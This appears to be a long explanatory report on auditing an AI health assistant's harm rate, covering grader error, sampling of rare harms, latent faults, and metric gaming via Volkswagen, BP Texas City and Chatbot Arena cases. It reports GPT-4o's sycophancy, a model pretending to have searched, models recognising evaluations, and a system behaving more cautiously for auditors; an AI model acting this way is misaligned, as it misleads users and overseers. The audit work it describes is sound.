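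Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the formula's denominator, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses, before trusting a correction. The health company's grader scores 0.899, which is excellent, but the correction is still unstable because the harm is so rare. Fiedler's other warning, that a grader's score can depend on which model it is marking, applies more directly. On a set of biology questions, one AI grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. The health company replaced its output classifier in November, so different kinds of dangerous answer may now be getting through, and the auditor shouldn't reuse grader error rates that staff measured before the change.

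A grader can also make errors that no formula can correct. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent's automated quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects in them. The Rogan–Gladen formula scales up the rate of flags, so it cannot recover the missed defects when there are no flags.

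The cause was an ordinary fault in how the system handled the AI grader's findings. The grader recorded a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but its scoring form covered only customer intent, brand voice and personalisation. The grader scored 113 of 114 notes about carts and order confirmations under brand voice. The gate did not use these scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An auditor could find a fault like this in an afternoon by tracing a few of the grader's flags through to the monthly report.

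### Reading flagged and unflagged conversations separately

Graders are more useful for sorting conversations than for counting harm. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the conversations into groups, samples each group separately, multiplies each group's harm rate by its size, and adds the results. The obvious groups are the conversations the grader flagged and those it didn't.

Doctors can read all 10,900 flagged conversations in about 360 hours. They find the 900 dangerous ones and discard the false alarms, so the auditor no longer needs to know the grader's specificity.

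The dangerous answers that the grader missed are harder to find because they are scattered among nearly ten million unflagged conversations. Suppose doctors read 30,000 of these and find no dangerous answers. By the rule of three, up to one in 10,000 unflagged conversations could still contain one, or up to 1,000 a month. The true number in the example is 100, but the doctors can't tell that from the sample. If there were 1,000, the total including the 900 known cases would be almost twice the assistant's limit.

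Stratifying still saves a great deal of work. If the assistant gives 800 dangerous answers a month, as claimed, the grader flags 720 of them, and the company keeps its promise as long as the grader misses no more than 280. An auditor who reads about 277,000 unflagged conversations and allows up to three misses has an 80% chance of establishing this. Including the flagged conversations, the auditor reads fewer than 290,000, compared with 1.4 million for a plain random sample. That would still take one doctor five years, and a company might reasonably decide that making the assistant safer is cheaper. If the assistant's rate of dangerous answers were a tenth of the limit, the zero-failure plan would usually be enough.

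The auditor can also form groups by subject. Parents who asked about children's medicine received 20 dangerous answers per 10,000 conversations but made up only 1% of the traffic. A plain sample of 30,000 conversations would include about 300 of theirs and probably no dangerous answers. If the auditor instead draws 3,000 conversations from this group, doctors should find about six.

### OpenAI's mental-health estimates

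In October 2025, OpenAI published rare real figures of this kind. It estimated the share of ChatGPT users whose conversations showed signs of three problems in a given week, and the share of messages that showed those signs.

| Sign | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

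The measured rate depends heavily on whether the unit is a user or a message. Emotional attachment looks five times as common among users as among messages. The two suicide figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the one for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the one for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI said that small differences in measurement could change the numbers significantly, that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods and users changed, and that later figures might not be comparable. It also acknowledged accepting some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. But it gave no confidence intervals or error rates for these estimates, and didn't explain how it calculated percentages from flagged conversations.

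If OpenAI's 0.15% were the raw output of a grader like the health company's, the Rogan–Gladen correction would lower it to about 0.06%. For 900 million weekly users, the estimated number of people showing signs of suicidal planning would fall from 1.35 million to about 500,000. OpenAI may well have corrected its figures already, but outsiders can't tell whether it has.

The percentages also describe the users' condition, not ChatGPT's behaviour. An auditor would want to know how often ChatGPT answered these people badly. OpenAI said that the rate of unsatisfactory responses in real conversations about self-harm had fallen by an estimated 65%, but it didn't publish the rate itself, so outsiders can't compare it with a limit. It did publish absolute scores on a test of difficult conversations, in which its new model met the company's standards 91% of the time. OpenAI chose those conversations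 because models tended to fail them, and it cautioned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) still used the 2025 estimate to arrive at 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI's more recent numbers come from tests. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that newer models followed the company's safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. That improvement on the test doesn't update the estimate of how many users are in distress.

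### Conversations the auditor can't read

People tell a health chatbot things they haven't told their families, and many would object to a stranger reading what they wrote. Companies can remove names and account details first, as OpenAI did automatically for the study by Williams and colleagues, which published only aggregate rates. But in a medical audit, the software may also remove evidence, such as a child's age and weight, which a doctor needs to judge whether a dose was safe.

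Leaving out people who refuse to share their data can bias the result. Suppose that a million of the health assistant's monthly conversations come from such users. The other nine million contain 720 dangerous answers, or 0.8 per 10,000, so the company appears to pass. But people who guard their privacy may be asking about overdoses or illegal drugs. If they receive dangerous answers at a rate of 3 per 10,000, their conversations contain 300 more, and the true total of 1,020 is over the limit. The auditor could ask the company to run its grader on the excluded conversations and hand over only the number of flags. That would at least show whether the excluded users are very different.

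Outside researchers usually have no access to logs. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute called WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free access. The researchers had newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the researchers used OpenAI's own recent conversations. An outsider could use WildChat to learn roughly which failures are common, but not to tell whether the health assistant's rate is 0.8 or 1.

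Simulated users avoid the privacy problem. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published an evaluation of 77 versions of AI systems in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in mental-health crises. To make the simulations more realistic, Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real people talk to their chatbots. The evaluation found that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes respond poorly to stories and roleplay about suicide. An auditor can use such a test to find weaknesses, but would also need to know how often each kind of conversation occurs in real life to calculate a harm rate.

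### Where sampling stops working

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure rule, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

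Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale, though a few million miles could be enough to assess injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths. Waymo's experience fits this conclusion, because it needed paying passengers and many software releases to reach 271.3 million driverless miles, which is nearly the distance required to assess deaths.

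The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. To show that a harm occurs less than once in 100 million conversations, the auditor needs 300 million conversations without it, which is all of the health assistant's traffic for two and a half years. Even if doctors read a whole month's conversations and found no such harm, the upper bound on the underlying risk would be 3 in 10 million, 30 times the threshold. The assistant's potentially fatal answers are more common, at one every two months, or one in 20 million conversations. Ruling out a higher rate would take 60 million conversations without such an answer, or six months of traffic, and the current output classifier has been running for only two months.

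Researchers are looking for ways to estimate rare behaviour without waiting for it. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before a model's release by having it continue conversations from its predecessor. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. For the newest model in the study, the worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It was for how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so it doesn't help with the fatal answers.

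In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of test prompts to forecast the risk of harmful answers across a much larger set. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that produced a safe answer in testing may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. They estimate this chance for each test prompt, take the ten riskiest prompts, and fit a line showing how the highest risk grows as the number of prompts increases. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and for misuse 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that the test prompts resemble real use and that attackers don't change their approach when they fail.

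Asking a model the same question many times can reveal harmful answers that a single try would miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. To avoid generating so many answers, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the inside of the model, which a company that rents its model from another company may be unable to give an auditor.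 It measures the risk of a given request, so the auditor would still have to find out how often users make that request.

Such shortcuts work best when the altered model produces the same kinds of harmful answer as the original, in the same proportions. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing methods do this. They generated a billion responses from a small model to learn what its rare behaviour looked like, and set 21 tasks with behaviours as rare as one in 100,000. No method was both efficient and accurate. The methods that came closest to the real distribution still had to sample the original model many times to find examples to learn from, and an auditor would be using a shortcut to avoid that repeated sampling.

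## How good outcomes can hide weak safeguards

Suppose independent doctors have confirmed the health company's count of 800 dangerous answers a month. The count then shows that the company kept its promise for the months they examined, but it is weaker evidence that the safeguards are sound, because users may have escaped harm for other reasons. The count can mislead in this way even if nobody cheats. A fault may show up only under conditions that haven't occurred yet, the system or its users may change after the measurement, an average may hide a bad case, or the metric may measure a different harm from the one that matters.

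### Faults that nothing has exposed

A latent fault is a weakness that causes no harm until some condition exposes it. For example, a flat battery in a smoke alarm does no harm until there is a fire, so a house that has never had a fire may still have an alarm that doesn't work.

In the health assistant, the fault might be a timeout. Say the engineers have set the system to send a draft answer unscored whenever the output classifier takes longer than two seconds, so that users aren't kept waiting. Traffic has never been heavy enough for this to happen. Then a flu epidemic overloads the classifier, and a million conversations go unscored in one day. If the other two safeguards alone let through 10 dangerous answers per 10,000 conversations, the result is

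1,000,000 × 10 / 10,000 = 1,000,

which is the company's allowance for a whole month. Until the epidemic, the fault adds nothing to the count, and a year of figures looks the same with or without it.

Something similar happened at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio. On 5 March 2002, during a shutdown for refuelling, staff found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Some of the water had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten through all 6.63 inches of the lid's carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which wasn't designed to withstand the pressure, had held back the water at about 2,150 pounds per square inch. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started losing its coolant.

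The lining held, so the plant had no accident to report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees American plants through numerical indicators and regular inspections. Its *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* found that NRC offices had regarded Davis-Besse as a "good performer". Regional managers were concentrating on plants that seemed to need more attention. The leak rate didn't alarm them either, although tests had indicated that leaking boric acid could corrode steel at about four inches a year, even when the leak was far below the usual permitted limit and too small for existing detectors to measure directly.

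There were many other signs. Staff used to replace the filters on the plant's radiation monitors once a month, but from late 1998 boric acid clogged them so quickly that they needed replacing weekly, and at times daily. Between November 1998 and May 1999 staff also had to clean the containment building's air coolers 17 times. They blamed a change to the piping of some safety valves, and they were partly right, because the leak rate fell when they reversed the change in May 1999. But the rate stayed between 0.1 and 0.3 gallons a minute, when less than 0.1 was normal, and the coolers needed another 11 cleanings before the 2002 shutdown. The filters had also begun to collect a reddish-brown material, and a laboratory found rust in it.

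Many people at the NRC knew about these symptoms, but nobody put them together. The plant's own quality auditors praised the staff for cleaning boric acid off the reactor lid in 2000. They based their praise on a written report of the problem and did not look at the lid, the cleaning work or the videotapes.

An auditor can look for latent faults by asking when a safeguard last faced the condition it was built for. If the health assistant has never had a traffic surge or a serious attack, its good record is no evidence of how it would handle either. Davis-Besse suggests that auditors can also look for staff treating the same symptom more and more often without finding its source. In an AI company, that might mean engineers who restart a classifier every few days, or keep adding phrases to a blocklist after complaints about the same kind of answer.

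### Changes after the measurement

Even a safeguard that has worked under real pressure may not work on next month's traffic. The health company's new output classifier made ten months of its data obsolete in a day, but users can have the same effect by changing how they use a system. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. A test set that represented users well in 2024 would have contained too few of these conversations in 2025.

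Attackers can change the rate of harm even faster. Suppose that, a week after the doctors finish reading, someone posts a prompt that gets the health assistant to recommend double the safe dose of a painkiller. If 5,000 people try it in a month and it works for 40% of them, the assistant gives 2,000 additional dangerous answers. Without any change by the company, the monthly total rises from 800 to 2,800, or 2.8 per 10,000 conversations.

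A clean record may also result from earlier models being too weak to cause harm, as it can with biological weapons. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the risk from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities.

The auditor can check for this by comparing the release log with the dates of the sampled conversations. If the log shows updates after the last conversation, the sample describes an older system. Changes among users appear in the traffic, for instance when conversations get longer, a new language becomes common, or hundreds of people send nearly identical messages. Any of these changes is a reason to measure the harm rate again, though none proves that it has risen.

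### Averages that conceal bad cases

Averages hid the danger to parents asking about children's medicine, and Waymo's low crash rate gave little information about how its cars behaved around school buses. The health company's average can also hide how severe the dangerous answers are, because the company counts them all equally.

The system gives 800 dangerous answers a month, of which an average of 0.5 are potentially fatal. A software update could prevent 100 of the less serious ones but make potentially fatal answers four times as common.

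| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Less serious answers per month | 799.5 | 699.5 |
| Potentially fatal answers per month | 0.5 | 2 |
| Total | 800 | 701.5 |

The total has improved by 12%, and the company could report this in good faith.

Giving more weight to serious harms helps less than it seems to. If a potentially fatal answer counts as 1,000 ordinary ones, the long-run average of the weighted total more than doubles after the update, from about 1,300 to 2,700. But at the old rate, about 60% of months contain no potentially fatal answer, so the weighted total would vary widely from month to month even if nothing had changed. It is better to report severe harms separately and look for other evidence about them.

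Auditors should be suspicious of a metric that the company can't break down by severity or type of user. They should also be suspicious when complaints cluster around one subject, especially if the sample contains only a few conversations about it.

### Injury rates at Texas City

An accurate metric with a full breakdown can still measure the wrong harm. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City were restarting a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid stood 158 feet high, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that ignited. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports 15 deaths and 180 injuries. The dead were contractors working in and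 around temporary trailers that BP had placed nearby.

In July 2004 the refinery had reported its "best ever" injury rate. Six days before the explosion, its manager gave supervisors a summary suggesting that safety performance so far in 2005 might also be the best ever. The injury rate mostly reflected falls and other accidents that hurt one worker at a time. Preventing explosions, which the industry calls process safety, depends on things like sound pipes and working alarms, so a refinery's injury rate can improve while its pipes corrode.

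After the explosion, BP set up an outside panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. BP did collect some better measures of process safety, such as the number of leaks, but it appears to have pooled much of the data before it reached executives, which made trends at a single refinery harder for them to notice.

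Other outcomes at Texas City were bad. In 2004 three workers died in two accidents, and a ruptured furnace pipe started a fire that caused $30 million in damage. BP executives considered further intervention but held back because injury rates had improved. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal workplace safety regulator made a related mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

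People at the refinery feared a catastrophic accident, a risk that the main safety figures didn't cover. In late 2004 consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, and found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts". The refinery's own safety plan for 2005 warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. An auditor could have found this mismatch in a few days by asking staff what they expected to go wrong and checking whether any reported metric would reveal it.

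### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had less warning in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The update, fully released by 25 April, made the model more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI said that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* also says the model endorsed harmful ideas.

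The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the model, but people often like being agreed with, so a more sycophantic model would probably do well in such a trial. The trial also relied partly on the same kind of feedback that had shaped the model in training, so it was a poor independent check.

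OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good results and went ahead with the release. On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

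OpenAI then announced changes to its release process:

- It would add tests for sycophancy.
- Problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, could block a release even if user trials looked good and the evidence was only qualitative.
- Some models would go to volunteers for an extra round of testing before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

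The second change matters most, because it lets testers' doubts stop a release despite good metrics. It is also the hardest to apply, because testers presumably have doubts about many releases that turn out fine, and OpenAI doesn't say in its account how strong a doubt must be to stop a release. An auditor could read the testers' comments on the last ten releases, identify the objections the company overruled, and check whether the problems testers raised later occurred.

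### Leading indicators and near misses

A leading indicator is a measure that worsens before harm occurs, such as the number of overdue repairs. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Both give an auditor something to count when the harm itself is too rare.

At Texas City, in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of its gauge. In nearly half of them it stayed there for over an hour. The control system had recorded all this, but operators did not report it and managers did not review the records. (The investigators classify near misses as "lagging" indicators, because something has already gone wrong by then. For an auditor worried about deaths, they still come early.)

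Near misses are useful because they are common enough to reveal a change quickly. Suppose the health assistant's escalation team steps in 200 times a month just before the assistant would have given a potentially fatal answer. If that number jumps to 300, the auditor can be practically certain within a month that something has changed. If actual fatal answers rose by the same proportion, from six a year to nine, the auditor would be much less sure, because an unchanged system would produce nine or more in about 15% of years. The auditor would still have to find out why the team was stepping in more often. The classifier may be getting worse, users may be asking riskier questions, or the team may be catching more.

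UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, applies this idea more systematically. Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon specialist who criticised aggregate crash dashboards, led the work on it. Under the standard, a company writes a safety case and attaches safety performance indicators to its claims. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it puts the claim in doubt even if nobody has been hurt. For instance, a safety case might claim that the car stops for school buses with flashing lights, and an indicator could count the times it fails to stop. Waymo's violations in Austin would have counted against that claim, although no child was hit.

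The health company could do the same with a claim that a human takes over every overdose conversation within two minutes. The indicator would be the share of users who wait longer. This method is better than a general dashboard because someone has to decide in advance which result would prove the company wrong, but it works only for claims the company has thought to make.

Leading indicators can be poor predictors, however. BP's figures for Texas City in the years before the explosion pointed in different directions.

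| Measure at Texas City | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks and other losses of containment | 399 | 607 |
| Process safety actions completed (target 90%) | 95% | 79% |
| Overdue equipment inspections | 2,105 | 1,788 |

Leaks at the refinery had become 52% more common, and staff were leaving more safety work unfinished. Yet a textbook leading indicator, the number of overdue inspections, was 8,050 in 2000 and had fallen since 2002. An auditor who relied on it would have thought the refinery was getting safer. The count was also incomplete because the refinery didn't track overdue piping inspections. Another BP refinery, Cherry Point, reported no overdue inspections in most years, but the Baker panel's consultants found several overdue vessel inspections and many overdue piping inspections there.

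The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel cautioned that leading indicators are "not absolutely predictive", because equipment can fail even when every inspection is up to date. Hindsight makes these indicators look more predictive than they are. After a disaster, investigators search the records for measures that had been getting worse, and in a large organisation they usually find some. They rarely study sites where the same measures worsened and nothing happened. BP's Toledo refinery had 99 leaks in 2005, more than five times as many as any of the company's three other refineries outside Texas City. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) mentions a fatal fire at Toledo, but it happened in 2022, far too late for the 2005 figures to count as a prediction.

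Another weakness of near misses is that people have to report them. According to Texas City's safety plan, staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences. Three of eight earlier incidents involving the same vent system were in none of BP's databases, and BP had investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. A fall in reported near misses can therefore mean either that a site has become safer or that its staff have become more afraid to report. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP to improve incident reporting and adopt new indicators. Auditors of AI systems have an advantage because software can log a blocked answer or a slow response without anyone having to report it.

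### Would a broken safeguard change the results?

Before relying on a good result, an auditor can ask how likely it would have been if the safeguard were broken. The result is evidence that the safeguard works only if a working safeguard makes that result more likely than a broken one would.

Waymo's injury record is evidence that its cars' brakes work in ordinary driving, because seriously defective braking would soon cause many more crashes. The injury rate at Texas City was not evidence that the level gauge worked, because a broken gauge would not have caused more falls among workers. At Davis-Besse, the absence of accidents did not show whether the reactor lid was solid steel or had a hole in it. The GPT-4o user trial was worse than uninformative about sycophancy, because sycophancy may have improved the ratings.

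The auditor has to consider one fault at a time and check whether the sample is large enough to reveal the difference that fault would make. With every safeguard in its usual state, a random sample of 30,000 of the health assistant's conversations should contain 2.4 dangerous answers on average.

| Fault in the health assistant | Dangerous answers per month | Expected in a sample of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
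| None | 800 | 2.4 |
| The output classifier stops working | 10,000 | 30 |
| Dangerous answers about children's medicine double | 1,000 | 3 |
| The classifier is skipped when traffic surges | 800 until a surge | 2.4 |
| Nobody on the escalation team answers at night | 800 | 2.4 |

The sample would immediately expose a complete failure of the classifier. Confirming the problem with children's medicine would still require a separate sample, since three dangerous answers could easily be due to chance.

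Reading more conversations from a quiet month would not reveal the surge fault, so the auditor should test a copy of the system by overloading it. The night-time fault doesn't affect the count either, because the company counts only what the assistant says, but the escalation log would show how long a user who has taken an overdose waits for a human.

The test covers only faults that someone has thought of. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update but had not included it in the release tests. An auditor should therefore review complaints and near misses, and talk to the people who run the system, before deciding which faults to put in the table.

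## How outcome metrics are gamed and how auditors catch it

A good count can mislead an auditor even if everyone at the company is honest. Once bonuses, a licence or a share price depend on the count, people also have a reason to improve it without making the system safer.

### Why a rewarded measure loses value

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England, wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, where relationships that officials relied on had broken down. Most people know Goodhart's law from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

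The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view in the 1970s while studying social programmes. Campbell's law adds that pressure on a number corrupts both the number and the activity it measures. School tests can have both effects. In The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese mentions the prosecution of about a dozen educators in Atlanta for cheating, and complaints that schools teach test-taking strategies at the expense of deeper knowledge.

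Honest people can also neglect important work because of a metric. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why with a model of a worker who divides effort between two equally tiring tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. If each hour on the measured task earns a bonus and an hour on the other earns nothing extra, the worker puts every hour into the measured task, however small the bonus is. An employer who needs both tasks done may do better to pay a flat salary, provided the worker will do some work without a bonus.

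If the health company pays its safety engineers $100 for every dangerous answer they remove from the monthly count, an engineer who spends a month on common dosing mistakes might remove 30 and earn $3,000. A colleague who spends the month fixing the timeout that skips the output classifier during traffic surges earns nothing, because there hasn't been a surge. Doubling the bonus widens the gap. Some engineers will still work on the timeout out of professional pride, but an auditor should find out whose pay depends on a metric and which safety work goes unrewarded.

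Companies can also meet a target while making something else worse. American regulators once required medicine containers that children couldn't open. Adults struggled with them too, and some left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Coglianese calls this tunnel vision in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*. The health assistant could similarly give fewer dangerous answers by refusing to discuss doses. An auditor who tracks refusals alongside the harm rate would notice this change.

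### Where gaming enters

Suppose the assistant gives 1,300 dangerous answers in 10 million conversations in a bad month. That is 1.3 per 10,000, which is over its limit of 1 per 10,000. The company has several ways to report a lower rate.

| Where the gaming enters | What the company does | Reported rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the harm | Stops counting the 350 dangerous answers that end with "ask your doctor" | 0.95 |
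| Choice of records | Leaves out 800,000 conversations with attachments, which contain 400 of the dangerous answers | 0.98 |
| Grading | Switches to a grader that finds only 75% of dangerous answers | 0.98 |
| Timing | Counts only during a week when the output classifier is on its strictest setting | 0.90 |
| Selective reporting | Draws five samples of 100,000 conversations and publishes the lowest result | 1 or less, 77% of the time |
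| Behaviour under test | Gives the auditor's accounts a more cautious version | As low as that version can go |

The 77% comes from chance alone. A sample of 100,000 conversations contains 13 dangerous answers on average, but has a 25% chance of containing ten or fewer. The chance that at least one of five samples contains ten or fewer is 1 − 0.75⁵, or roughly 77%.

Three defensible choices that each lower the reported rate by 10% would together reduce it from 1.3 to 0.95. An auditor should therefore list every choice that affects the rate and calculate the rate under the alternatives.

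### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaves differently when tested. American regulators measured a car's emissions on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill, while it ran through a fixed schedule of speeds. The limit for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

Volkswagen installed software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. According to the official violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software checked whether the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure matched the conditions of the official procedure. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* that the cars ran their full emissions controls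 only during the test. In normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the limit.

Repeating the official test could not have revealed this, because the cars passed it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, paid engineers at West Virginia University to put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drive them around California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results from five routes. A state laboratory also tested two of the cars on a dynamometer.

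| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hills | Not tested |

The researchers had checked the cars' computers and found no fault codes. They also drove with warm engines, which should pollute less than the cold start in the laboratory test. Ordinary faults and cold engines therefore couldn't explain why the same two cars were clean in the laboratory and very dirty outside it. This difference made the results suspicious. A high reading on the road alone did not prove cheating, since car C also exceeded the limit on hills.

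The results also depended on the choice of roads. On flat motorway, with cruise control set to 120 kilometres an hour, car B stayed within the emissions limit, so researchers who had driven only there would have found nothing wrong with it.

Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers and limited their conclusions to the three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that cars A and B were Volkswagens. The EPA issued its violation notice on 18 September 2015, sixteen months after the engineers' report, and Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained the software. Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reported that the EPA then told carmakers it would add tests designed to find such devices.

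### The truck engines of 1998

The EPA had dealt with a very similar case in the 1990s, when it tested heavy truck engines in a laboratory at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, then averaged the results. The engines passed, but after a truck had been on the open road for a while, its computer allegedly changed the fuel mix to improve performance, and emissions rose.

Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the excess nitrogen oxide emissions at more than a million tons. They cite an estimate that this was equivalent to adding 65 million cars to American roads, and say it may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. In October 1998 seven manufacturers agreed to an $83.4 million penalty and more than $1 billion in total spending, according to EPA's *Mack Trucks Diesel Engine Settlement*. The manufacturers denied installing illegal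 devices, and the case never went to a verdict.

Coglianese and Nash argue that the EPA could easily have anticipated the Volkswagen scandal from this experience. In their view, regulators failed to learn that companies respond to a test once they know what it is. Regulators need to predict those responses and keep looking for signs of evasion. The EPA did learn part of this lesson. The campaign group PEER points out that the 1998 settlement required manufacturers to test truck engines in use. But Volkswagen evaded the rules for cars for nearly seven years, even though the EPA had accused it of using a defeat device in 1973.

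The law already banned devices that cheat emissions tests, but the ban didn't stop Volkswagen while nobody was looking for them. Better measurement of emissions exposed the company. The case shows that outcome evidence can be useful, but that auditors shouldn't rely on outcomes measured under conditions the auditee can recognise.

On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the "Volkswagen problem" of making safety evaluations proof against deception. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that AI models increasingly recognise tests, and the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A random sample of past conversations with real users largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests, because nobody was testing the model during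 those conversations.

### Twenty-seven attempts at a ranking

Developers can report results selectively without special software. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into scores, so that the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. The method assumes that each published score is a fair sample of the model's performance.

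In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies were testing many unreleased versions at once without having to publish all the scores. Between January and March 2025, Google tested 10 such versions and Meta tested 27, with Meta's tests coming shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta tested another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images.

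A company that publishes the best of several scores will on average publish a higher one than a company that tests only one version. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 is about 1.5σ above the average, and the best of 27 about 2σ. The published score is misleading to the extent that the scores differ by luck rather than because some versions are better.

Singh and colleagues measured the effect by entering the same model twice without telling the ranking's operators. The identical copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

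LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of the study and attributed the difference between the identical copies to statistical noise. That was correct, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But as the researchers argued, a company that can choose the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

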